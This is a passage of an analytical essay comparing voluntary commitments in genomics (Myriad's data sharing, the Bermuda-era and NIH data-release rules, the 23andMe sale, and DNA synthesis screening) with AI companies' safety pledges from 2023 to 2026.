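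Such statements could embarrass Myriad but carried no penalty. They probably somewhat damaged its reputation among genetic counsellors, who advise patients on which tests to take. Matt Burgess, the counsellor who interviewed Manley, had been apprehensive about taking a contract at Myriad, partly because it did not contribute to ClinVar. Manley acknowledged that the pressure had gone on for years, and for most of that time the company did not change its policy.

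Insurers had more power because they paid for the tests. In 2013 Cook-Deegan and colleagues proposed that insurers refuse to pay for an interpretation unless the laboratory shared the data behind it. Aetna, a large American insurer, adopted a version of this. By 2016 it contracted with new BRCA laboratories only if they reported their variants to ClinVar, according to Clinical Laboratory News. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that some healthcare providers had also decided to order tests only from laboratories that shared their data.

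Aetna's condition worked like a funder mandate, but it applied to new laboratories, which already had a commercial reason to share data. Myriad had agreements with about 2,500 insurers and other payers by 2012, so a rule for newcomers would probably not have covered the company with the most to contribute. In 2017, the geneticist Heidi Rehm was still calling for regulators, journals and insurers to make sharing compulsory.

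### Myriad's policy since 2022

Myriad eventually changed its policy. BioUtah's summary, *Myriad Genetics Issues 2022 Environmental, Social and Governance Report*, listed hereditary cancer and prenatal data among the information Myriad was sharing with ClinVar. Manley credited a new chief executive, who had asked why the company did not contribute. She added that better technology had eased some of the old problems, and that Myriad was committed to further submissions. In December 2023 the company also launched a registry covering more than one million patients, which Myriad Genetics (2023) described as freely available for research.

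The change came about nine years after the Supreme Court ruling, when competitors had already built much of a substitute for Myriad's data. Myriad therefore gave up less by sharing than it would have in 2013. Celera, too, released its sequence only after a free version had taken away most of its value. Manley's account of the new chief executive may well be accurate, but the new chief executive faced an easier decision than his predecessors.

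Myriad still appears to have a policy of sharing data in 2026, but it has shared unevenly. ClinVar's *Myriad Genetics, Inc* page lists 15,099 submissions, the latest from April 2024. The table compares the two BRCA genes with the five cancer genes for which Myriad has submitted the most.

| Gene | Main cancer risk | Myriad's submissions |
|---|---|---|
| APC | Bowel | 1,549 |
| MSH6 | Bowel and womb | 1,189 |
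| MSH2 | Bowel and womb | 1,041 |
| PALB2 | Breast | 909 |
| MLH1 | Bowel and womb | 885 |
| BRCA2 | Breast and ovarian | 185 |
| BRCA1 | Breast and ovarian | 119 |

The two genes on which Myriad built its business account for 2 percent of its submissions. Those 304 submissions are also far fewer than the 1,433 uncertain BRCA variants in the study that used its database before 2007. Manley said that variants from 25 years ago were not in the format ClinVar requires. The BRCA records are the company's oldest, so the need to convert them may explain part of the shortfall. A shortfall would also appear if Myriad were sharing least where its private data gave it the biggest advantage.

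## Data sharing after 2003: personal genomes, unmet rules and the sale of 23andMe

The Human Genome Project's 2003 sequence was a composite from several anonymous donors, so posting it overnight exposed nobody's medical history. Over the next decade, researchers began sequencing thousands of individuals and linking each genome to a health record. Privacy then became a good reason not to release everything immediately. Scientists also had an older reason to withhold data, because others might use it to publish first.

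### Fort Lauderdale: free data and a request for courtesy

The 24-hour deadline that people associate with Bermuda came from a funder a year later. In April 1997 NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, told its large sequencing centres to release assemblies of at least 2 kilobases within 24 hours of producing them, according to NHGRI (2003). A centre using the shotgun method could obey this rule and still release nothing for months, because it does not assemble its sequence until late in the project.

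NHGRI closed the gap in December 2000 by asking the centres to release their raw machine readings every week. Anyone could use the readings, but in return for releasing them, a centre could require that nobody else publish an assembly of the whole genome, or another large-scale analysis, before it had published its own. Few people noticed this condition until early 2002, when scientists began to argue over whether public data should carry any limits.

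The Wellcome Trust brought about 40 people to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003 to settle the argument. They included data producers, users, journal editors and funders. The group extended the Bermuda Principles to all sequence data, and recommended rapid release for any "community resource project", meaning one whose main purpose is to make something for other scientists to use. It then gave each party duties:

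- Funders would make free release a condition of their grants and check that it happened. They would also pay producers to analyse their own data.
- Producers would release data immediately and without restrictions. Where possible, they would publish a description of the project at the start, so that others had something to cite.
- Users would cite the source and respect the producers' interest in publishing their own analysis.

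Only the first two duties were backed by funding. The meeting's report, the Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), conceded that nobody could guarantee producers the first publication without restrictions that would defeat the purpose of early release. Producers were to treat occasional breaches of etiquette as a "necessary risk". A user who published a sequencing centre's planned analysis before the centre did would face disapproving colleagues and perhaps a hostile reviewer, but no formal penalty.

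The report also observed that producers "often face relatively little direct competition". A large centre with a unique facility and a long grant could lose a paper without much harm, but a small laboratory with one data set might lose its only paper. The meeting left release voluntary for ordinary research like the small laboratory's, so the strictest version of the norm applied to the scientists whom competition threatened least.

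### Toronto: a narrower rule for more kinds of data

By 2009 sequencing was cheap enough for many more laboratories to produce large data sets. That May, Genome Canada and other funders held a meeting in Toronto to decide how far to extend early release. The participants wanted it for DNA data and also for data on proteins, chemical structures and some groups of patients.

They also limited it, recommending that funders require early release for large reference collections that many people would use, while a laboratory testing its own hypothesis could wait until it published. Data producers could ask others to hold off publishing overall analyses of a new data set, ideally for no more than a year. The Fort Lauderdale meeting had rejected formal restrictions of this sort, and the Toronto version was still only a request.

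Participants reported that outsiders' papers had rarely affected the producers' later ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the participants already favoured early release and did not count the cases. They also acknowledged that many scientists outside the major centres did not know the details of the earlier agreements. Most of the people making the Bermuda promise had attended the meeting, but by 2009 the field was too large for that.

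### How controlled access works

Removing the name from a genome doesn't make it anonymous, because a relative's DNA in another database can help identify its owner. By August 2014, researchers had shown that they could identify participants in supposedly anonymous collections, as The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules* reported. A person whose genome leaks cannot change it.

The usual answer is controlled access. The NIH's main database for this purpose is dbGaP, which links genetic data to traits and diseases. The procedure, as the NIH (2014) set it out, is roughly this:

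1. The scientist removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, and gives each person a random code. The scientist's institution keeps the key.
2. The institution certifies that sharing is consistent with what participants agreed to, and lists any limits. Participants might have agreed only to research on one disease, for example.
3. Another scientist who wants the data describes the project they have in mind.
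4. An NIH committee checks the request against the limits.
5. If the committee approves, the scientist may use the data for that project but may not pass them on to anyone without approval.

By 2014, the NIH had found people breaking these terms. Some had shared data with unapproved colleagues or used the data for research they had not described. The agency said that it had caught the violations before the research was complete and that no participants had been harmed.

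The NIH's ban on redistributing data resembles Celera's terms and has some of the same drawbacks, but the reason for it seems to be privacy. The NIH does not sell exemptions, and it allowed open release where participants had explicitly consented, so the restriction depended on their wishes rather than on a competitor's plans.

### The NIH's deadlines since 2014

The 2014 policy applied to NIH-funded studies that produce large-scale genomic data, generally from 100 or more people. In October 2020 the NIH announced a broader policy on all scientific data, which took effect in January 2023 (NIH, 2020). In December 2025 the agency proposed revising the 2014 policy and adding one on controlled access.

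| NIH rule | Data covered | When others should get the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, genome institute | Assemblies from large sequencing centres | Within 24 hours |
| 2014, in force from 2015 | Large-scale human genomic data | Six months after submission begins, or when a journal accepts the first paper, if sooner |
| 2020, in force from 2023 | All scientific data that a project's approved plan commits it to share | On publication or at the end of the grant, whichever is first |
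| December 2025 proposal | Genomic data from 100 people or more | Within six months of producing them, with a fallback to the 2023 deadline |

The six months in the 2014 policy started only when the scientist had cleaned the data and begun submitting them, typically about three months after producing them. The American standard therefore allowed a delay of about nine months. Francis Collins had threatened in 1997 to exclude Germany from the Human Genome Project over delays of that length, and he was director of the whole NIH when it adopted the 2014 policy. The comparison is a little unfair, because Germany had allowed companies early access to the data and the NIH did not.

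The delay was meant to protect scientists' credit. Under its previous policy, from 2007, the NIH had released data to approved users immediately but barred them from publishing for 12 months. Users found the embargo dates hard to track, especially when one data set had several, so the agency switched to delaying the release itself. During the consultation, some scientists asked for a delay of 12 or 18 months, while others cited the Bermuda principles and asked for a shorter one.

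Both policies become terms of the grant, so the NIH can penalize a breach by withholding money under the first or ending the grant under the second. It can also count a breach against future applications. But the 2023 policy only requires scientists to write a data plan and follow it. Although many people had asked the NIH to make sharing the default, it decided against a uniform duty to share. It chose to "expect" as much sharing as is appropriate, with exceptions for legal, ethical and technical reasons. A scientist whose approved plan is to share little can therefore comply by following it.

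National security has since become a third reason to restrict data sharing. In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in China, Russia and other countries on the US government's list of "countries of concern" from its controlled-access databases. In September it issued common security standards for those databases (NIH 2025).

The December proposal (NIH, 2025) would make controlled access the default for human genomic data and ten other types, including facial scans and personal health data. Scientists could release such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or treaty allowed it. A website that only asks users to register would not count as controlled access. NIH took comments until 18 March 2026 and has published them in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026).

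### Was there a broken promise?

Twenty years after the draft genome, the journalist Powell argued in *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (2021) that the field had failed to live up to the Bermuda Principles. Laboratories had by then collected genetic data on tens of millions of people. Anyone should have been able to get the data behind a published study, but even scientists were struggling to. An accompanying Nature editorial, *The next 20 years of human genomics must be more equitable* (2021), also found that open access was uneven.

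The complaint treats two promises as one. Powell describes the Bermuda Principles as requiring release ideally within 24 hours, with "no delays, no exceptions". The delegates had agreed to something looser, and the large centres covered by the agreement eventually mostly kept to it. Scientists have more often broken a later, more ordinary promise to share data once a paper is published. Journals and funders made this a general rule for thousands of laboratories that never took part in the Bermuda meetings.

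The best-known count of compliance covers studies of gene expression, or which genes are active in a tissue. In *Who Shares? Who Doesn't?* (2011), Heather Piwowar searched public databases for the data behind 11,603 papers published between 2000 and 2009 and found it for 25 percent. The share rose from under 5 percent in 2001 to between 30 and 35 percent by the end of the period. These figures are now old, and the true ones are probably higher, since some authors may have posted data in places she did not search. But most of these authors do not seem to have met a standard much weaker than Bermuda's.

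Her results also help to separate the causes. Authors who had studied cancer or human subjects were least likely to share, which fits privacy as an explanation, although doctors' habits may differ from biologists' for other reasons. Authors were more likely to share if the journal had a strong policy or the work had drawn on many NIH grants. That suggests rules made a difference, though scientists with many grants also have more staff to handle the sharing.

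Differences between countries' laws add to the privacy problem. Cook-Deegan and colleagues list varied national rules on privacy and research ethics among the main constraints on daily release. A scientist may be free to share a genome with a colleague at home but not with one abroad.

Cost has a smaller but steady effect. Scientists told the NIH in 2013 that checking and depositing large data sets would take money away from research. The agency replied that the costs were "not trivial" but worth paying, and it lets applicants include them in their budgets. But researchers must spend that money before the grant ends, even if the data need looking after for years.

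Enforcement is weaker than the penalties suggest, because a missing data set is hard to notice. The genome centres of the 1990s could check on each other, but now NIH staff typically check compliance when scientists file annual progress reports, which outsiders do not see. Recent pressure for closer monitoring has focused on leaks rather than on scientists who never deposit their data. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the NIH check proactively whether scientists who receive genomic data keep them secure.

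Commercial interest explains much less of this than it did of Celera's behaviour. The delays in the NIH's rules exist mostly because academics compete with each other to publish, and would probably be there even if no company had ever sequenced a gene. Companies matter more for data that no grant covers, such as Myriad's records on breast cancer genes and the far larger collections that consumer testing firms built.

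### What 23andMe promised its customers

23andMe, which Anne Wojcicki co-founded in California in 2006, sold saliva tests for ancestry and health information. By 2025 it had about 15 million customers, roughly 80 percent of whom had agreed to let it use their data for research. The drug company GSK had invested $300 million in 23andMe in 2018 as part of a partnership to look for new medicines.

23andMe had promised that customers would control who saw their data, which is close to the opposite of promising to make it public. Customers could withdraw from research or delete their accounts. The company would then stop using their data in new studies, though it could not undo research already under way.

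23andMe's privacy statement also said that if the company went bankrupt or merged, it could sell or transfer customers' information, and that the statement would still apply under the new owner. This protected customers less than it appeared to, because the new owner could revise the statement, just as 23andMe could. The main US law on medical privacy generally covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, and does not cover a company that sells tests directly to consumers.

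23andMe filed for bankruptcy in Missouri on 23 March 2025. Sales had fallen because most people need an ancestry test only once, and in 2023 hackers had obtained data on 6.9 million customers. Wojcicki resigned as chief executive so that she could bid for the company. A bankruptcy court tries to raise money for creditors, and the genetic database was one of 23andMe's most valuable assets.

Many customers asked 23andMe to delete their data before they knew who would buy the company. Its interim chief executive told Congress that about 1.9 million, some 15 percent, had done so by June. Customers' right to have their data deleted gave any buyer a reason to sound trustworthy, because each deletion made the database less valuable.

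### The bids, the states and the ombudsman

Regeneron, a drug company, won an auction in May with a bid of $256 million and promised to follow the existing privacy policy. Wojcicki's new nonprofit, the TTAM Research Institute, then offered more. The court allowed another round, and TTAM won in June with $305 million. It made the same privacy promise.

In March, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, wrote that any buyer should have to keep 23andMe's promises. On 9 June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the company from selling genetic data without each customer's express consent. They argued that a genome is not an ordinary business asset like a mailing list. Several states have laws requiring consent before a testing company gives genetic data to a third party.

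Under US bankruptcy law, if a sale of personal data may conflict with the seller's privacy policy, the court can have an independent ombudsman examine the sale, and the judge must consider whether it would break other laws. Neil Richards, a privacy scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, took the role in the 23andMe case. He doubted that customers had understood what they were agreeing to and favoured asking them for separate consent.

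The judge, Brian Walsh, approved the sale on 27 June without that requirement. In the final deal, 23andMe moved the business into a new company, which TTAM bought. This let the lawyers argue that customers' data were staying with the same business under a different owner, and Walsh found that the arrangement did not violate the states' genetic privacy laws. Most of the states had dropped their objections by then. California had not, but the sale closed on 14 July.

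TTAM accepted several terms along the way:

- It would keep the existing privacy policy, including customers' right to delete their data and withdraw from research.
- It would email customers before the sale closed, so that they had time to leave.
- It would not pass the genetic data on in a later sale or bankruptcy unless the recipient adopted the same policies and obeyed the relevant laws.
- It would set up a privacy advisory board within 90 days and report to state attorneys general on its privacy programme.
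- It would offer customers two years of free monitoring for identity theft.

The first of these repeated what 23andMe had already told its customers. The limit on resale and the reports to the states were more useful, because they let someone other than the customer notice a breach and object to it.

### Whether the promise passed a test

The promise formally remained in force after the sale, and customers kept the rights they had before. But the sale went ahead without the customer consent that the ombudsman and the states had wanted, so data was transferred even for customers who had missed the emails or died.

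The sale was also a fairly easy test of the privacy policy. Both leading bidders agreed to the policy, so Walsh never had to choose between a high bid on weak terms and a lower one that protected customers. The winner was the company's founder, who had reasons to care about its reputation, though she had also been in charge during the 2023 breach. Her nonprofit, TTAM, has no shareholders but still has to cover its expenses. If it runs short of money, its database will again be the obvious thing to sell.

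The terms on resale and reporting probably depended on legal pressure rather than goodwill. 23andMe had no funder that could threaten its grant, but it needed a court's approval to complete its $305 million sale. The attorneys general could therefore delay the deal, and they used that power to obtain conditions. They have no such power when a company changes its privacy policy outside bankruptcy. In 2025, a group of US senators tried to make the protection more general with the Don't Sell My DNA Act, a bill that would require a bankrupt company to get customers' consent before selling their genetic data.

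Grant terms still required scientists to share data after Bermuda, but the NIH relaxed the deadlines as the requirement spread to people with more to lose. Only their colleagues' opinions ever held data users to the courtesy requested at Fort Lauderdale. According to the Toronto participants, that arrangement mostly held, perhaps because being scooped harmed the producers less than they had feared.

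## Screening DNA orders: a safety norm among competing gene synthesis firms

The promises described so far were about who could see or use genetic data. The closest thing in genomics to an AI company's safety commitment comes from companies that make DNA to order. In 2009 five competing firms promised to check every order for sequences that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. No law required this screening, and it added to their costs.

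### What the companies sell and what they check

Gene synthesis makes DNA, whereas sequencing reads it. A customer sends a sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule from chemicals and ships it. Some companies sell whole genes, and others sell short strands called oligonucleotides. Manufacturers also sell benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms.

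The danger became widely known in 2002, when scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. Four years later, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 letters, for delivery to a house in London. Scientists had advised the reporter on how to keep the order harmless. But according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a history by researchers at the RAND Corporation (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the article reported that many suppliers checked their orders inconsistently or not at all.

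Screening means checking both the customer and the sequence. The company confirms who the customer is and checks their name against government lists of prohibited buyers. Software then compares the order with a database of regulated pathogens and with a general sequence collection such as GenBank. Harmless organisms share a lot of DNA with dangerous ones, so the software raises many false alarms. An expert reviews each serious match and decides whether to accept the order, ask for more information or refuse.

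### From a "standards war" to a common protocol

Seven companies formed the first screening consortium in the summer of 2006, soon after the *Guardian* article. They wanted to make misuse harder and to have sensible regulation in place before anything went wrong. The group worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

Five German firms set up a second group in 2007 and drafted a code of conduct under which experts would review matches. Expert review was expensive, and the price of synthetic DNA was falling. In the summer of 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed a cheaper method in which software would compare orders with a list of worrying sequences and no expert would look at the results. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war".

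Critics said the cheaper standard would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and by September GeneArt and DNA2.0 had withdrawn it. On 19 November the two companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required expert review much as the German code did. A GenScript executive said in the founding announcement that "achieving real gains in biosecurity requires harmonization of screening" (ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*).

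The US government probably influenced the outcome. Officials had been working on screening guidance since 2007 and published a draft eight days after the consortium's launch. A firm that adopted a weak standard that autumn risked having to replace it almost immediately or giving the government a reason to regulate.

The protocol has five parts:

- Members screen the full sequence of every gene order.
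- They check every customer, and supply genes from regulated pathogens only to legitimate laboratories.
- They keep screening records for at least eight years.
- They refuse suspicious orders and report them.
- They follow the laws on dangerous pathogens and exports.

The consortium's five founders together had 80 percent of the synthetic DNA market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). That figure probably refers to whole genes, because most suppliers at the time sold only short strands. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says it has most of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

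### How a firm could profit by not screening

The cost of expert review does not fall when DNA gets cheaper. When the US health department asked for comments on its screening guidance in 2020, respondents said that screening had risen markedly as a share of the cost of making short strands. Suppose screening adds $5 to the cost of an average order. A competitor that skips it can make the same profit while charging 1 percent less when the order sells for $500, and 10 percent less once the price has fallen to $50.

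Honest customers also have little reason to pay the difference. Screening protects the public, but the customer gets the same DNA, perhaps after a delay and some questions. A company that screens is therefore at a disadvantage on both price and convenience.

Several things made it easier for members to keep screening anyway. The founders held so much of the market that each one's main competitors also paid for screening. Refusing an order seldom lost a firm much revenue, because few customers have a use for the genes of a regulated pathogen. Free software has since made screening cheaper. SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, screens orders in encrypted form, so customers do not have to reveal their designs.

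The firms were also protecting themselves. US law already restricted who could have some of the sequences they screened for, and a supplier could be liable for selling one to the wrong person. A 2004 law made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and manufacturers worried that they might unknowingly help someone break it. Screening the most dangerous orders was therefore less voluntary than it looked. If a terrorist used DNA bought online, the whole industry would suffer, including companies that had sold nothing to the attacker.

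### Who kept to the norm

The large firms appear to have kept to the protocol. They recruited competitors, including the Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke, and revised it in 2017, 2020 and 2024, mostly to make their own requirements stricter. In 2015 a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, the research organisation that Venter founded after leaving Celera, found that voluntary compliance with the US guidance was "pervasive".

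This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Bermuda centres, because outsiders can't see when a company skips a check. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), firms must show that they can screen to join the consortium, but nobody is required to test them again. So the consortium's record shows that companies continued to profess the norm for 17 years, but outsiders mostly have to take their word for how carefully they followed it.

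The voluntary norm did not constrain companies that never joined. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones were inconsistent. A consortium with most of the world's capacity can still leave out many small companies, and a malicious customer needs only one of them to fill an order. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that the funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio presumably thinks the industry has not yet met these targets.

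### Reaching non-members through their customers

A government can put pressure on companies outside the consortium without regulating them, by telling the scientists it funds to buy only from suppliers that screen. Companies that don't screen then lose those customers. Grant conditions enforced the Bermuda Principles in a similar way, except that here the funder is trying to change the behavior of its grantees' suppliers rather than of the grantees themselves.

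Advisers to the US government recommended this in 2006, and the Venter Institute's report made the case again in 2015, but the government didn't adopt it until 2024.

| Date | US measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Health department guidance | Asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to screen |
| October 2023 | Revised guidance | Extended the request to RNA, shorter sequences, makers of benchtop machines and users |
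| September 2024 | White House framework | Told federally funded buyers to use suppliers that screen, from 26 April 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive order 14292 | Ordered a revised or new framework within 90 days |
| November 2026 | National policy | Limits federally funded buyers to certified suppliers, in full force from October 2027 |

The 2010 guidance was voluntary even for scientists with federal grants. Some people in the industry complained that it set a lower standard than companies had already adopted.

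The 2024 framework had a purchasing condition but no good way to check compliance, because suppliers certified themselves. President Joe Biden had ordered two agencies to develop technical standards and stress tests, but neither had produced them by January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked the order. One supporter of mandatory screening argues in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a rule without audits or penalties amounts to a voluntary guideline.

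Trump's own order came nine days after the framework's first requirements were due to start. It called for stronger enforcement and for a way to cover research that receives no federal funding. The replacement framework was due in August 2025 but did not appear until 5 November 2026, and for those 15 months suppliers did not know what the government would require of them. The consortium's protocol did not depend on either president's order, which was an advantage of having a private norm as well as a public rule.

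The new policy is much stricter. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a certified supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get past their defences. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

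*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports reactions collected by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but thought some key terms were vague.

The policy still does not cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has no such reason to screen and can still undercut competitors that do. A future president could also change the policy without Congress's approval.

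Purchasing conditions work better across borders. US customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and a foreign company that wants the federally funded part of that business has to meet the American standard. Mehta and Hopkins point out that this requires no agreement between governments, which is useful with China, the largest market with no national screening guidance.

### Britain and the European Union

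Britain published its own guidance in October 2024. It resembles the American guidance of 2023 and applies to buyers as well as suppliers, but it is voluntary and lacks even the funding condition the United States had already adopted.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, introduced in December 2025, would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders. Unlike the American policy, it would apply regardless of who funds a supplier's customers. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

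### AI executives and DNA companies ask for a law

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's chief AI officer, signed an open letter asking the US Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for all suppliers of synthetic DNA and makers of synthesis machines. Other signers included scientists, former national security officials and executives of several DNA companies, among them James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the consortium's board (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

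The signatories argued that AI might erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons out of most people's reach, although they called the evidence on current risks "genuinely mixed". They also said the case for screening did not depend on any view of AI. Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted the letter to the White House science office within three weeks.

The DNA companies had a commercial reason to sign as well as a public-spirited one. They were already paying to screen orders, and a law would make their competitors pay too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can entrench large companies, which can comply more easily, and suggest public standards and a competitive market in screening services to keep costs down for small ones. The companies' request can still be a good one despite their self-interest, because they had kept up a voluntary commitment for years and knew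 from experience what it cost them when competitors did not.

The AI executives gave up less by signing. They asked Congress to regulate companies that make DNA, and the rules would not have required an AI company to test a model or delay its release. Their signatures show that they accept the argument for binding rules when another industry has to comply.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress could do what the letter asked. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one in January 2026, and a House bill followed on 31 August. NTI, which campaigns to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge the bills and pass the combined version early in its next term. Unless Congress passes a law, an American company that sells DNA only to private customers can decide whether to screen orders.

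## What AI companies promised from 2023 to 2026, and what they did

The AI executives who asked Congress in June 2026 to regulate DNA suppliers had been making promises about their own products for three years. The most demanding came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023 it published the industry's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with one that depends largely on what its competitors do.

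### How a pause differs from a data release

Following either the Bermuda Principles or Anthropic's pause clause meant giving up an advantage over rivals, but the two differed in almost every other way.

| | Bermuda Principles, 1996 | Anthropic's pause clause, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Release unfinished sequence automatically, "preferably daily" | Pause training or delay release if the required safeguards are not ready |
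| Trigger | An assembly longer than 1,000 letters | A model that reaches a dangerous level of capability |
| Who decides whether the trigger applies | Anyone who can count letters | The company |
| Who could see a breach | Anyone who visited the centre's website | Mainly the company's own staff |
| How often the duty arises | Every day | Perhaps once in several years |

No simple test can show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they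 finish.

The company therefore has to make a judgement, and it would also bear the cost of a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

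Other scientists could see the gap the next day if a sequencing centre stopped posting, but a company that trains a model without the required safeguards leaves no such gap, especially if it uses the model only internally. The centres also had to keep their promise every day, so others could compare a slow centre's record from year to year, while a company that has never had to pause has no such record.

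A company that pauses also has more to lose than the genome scientists did. They risked losing credit for discoveries, but they kept their grants and could analyse the data they had just released. A company that pauses still has to pay for its staff and computers, and its customers can switch to a competitor's newer model. Investors may object too. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had issued a prospectus to sell shares to the public.

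The benefit of a pause also depends more on competitors than the benefit of publishing DNA sequence did. When the Sanger Centre posted sequence, scientists could use it whatever Celera did. If one AI company pauses and its competitors carry on, the public is safer from that company's models but may be hardly any safer overall. An AI company can therefore argue that keeping its promise achieves little unless others pause too, which would have been a weak excuse for withholding sequence.

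Genome researchers promised openness, but in AI openness can conflict with safety. A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers study the model, but publication cannot be undone. That permanence helped keep DNA sequences public, but it also prevents a developer from recalling a model that turns out to be dangerous.

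### The White House commitments of 2023

President Joe Biden's White House secured the first major promises in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- Have staff and outsiders try to provoke dangerous behaviour in a model before release, a practice known as red-teaming.
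- Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
- Protect unreleased model weights from theft.
- Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
- Help people recognise content made by AI.
- Publish what models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them.
- Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
- Use AI to work on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

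The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company behind the leaders had no commitments to meet until it overtook them. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the text to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

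*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the 16 companies had done. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for answers in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

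The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, got the six highest scores. Membership may have helped, since sharing information through such a forum earned points. These companies were also among the largest AI developers, with more staff to write safety documents.

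The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Of the 16 companies, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points. The other 11 may still have protected their weights. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they had good reason not to describe their security in detail. Some of the 11 also mostly did not develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept its word without leaving public evidence.

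The study also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI had paid outsiders to test GPT-4 before it signed the commitments, and it would have earned points for continuing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that readers can see what was new. The White House had not set up any way to monitor the commitments.

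None of the 30 questions is about whether a company delayed or withheld a model, because the commitments mostly concerned testing, research and disclosure. A company could have scored 100 percent without letting a competitor get ahead. The study is therefore a fair measure of how well companies documented promises that required fairly little sacrifice. The average company could document only about half of them.

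### Seoul, and a duty to hold models back

The next set of promises did cover holding models back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before a follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025. They included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quoted Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, on the central promise that, in extreme cases, the companies would "not develop or deploy" models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

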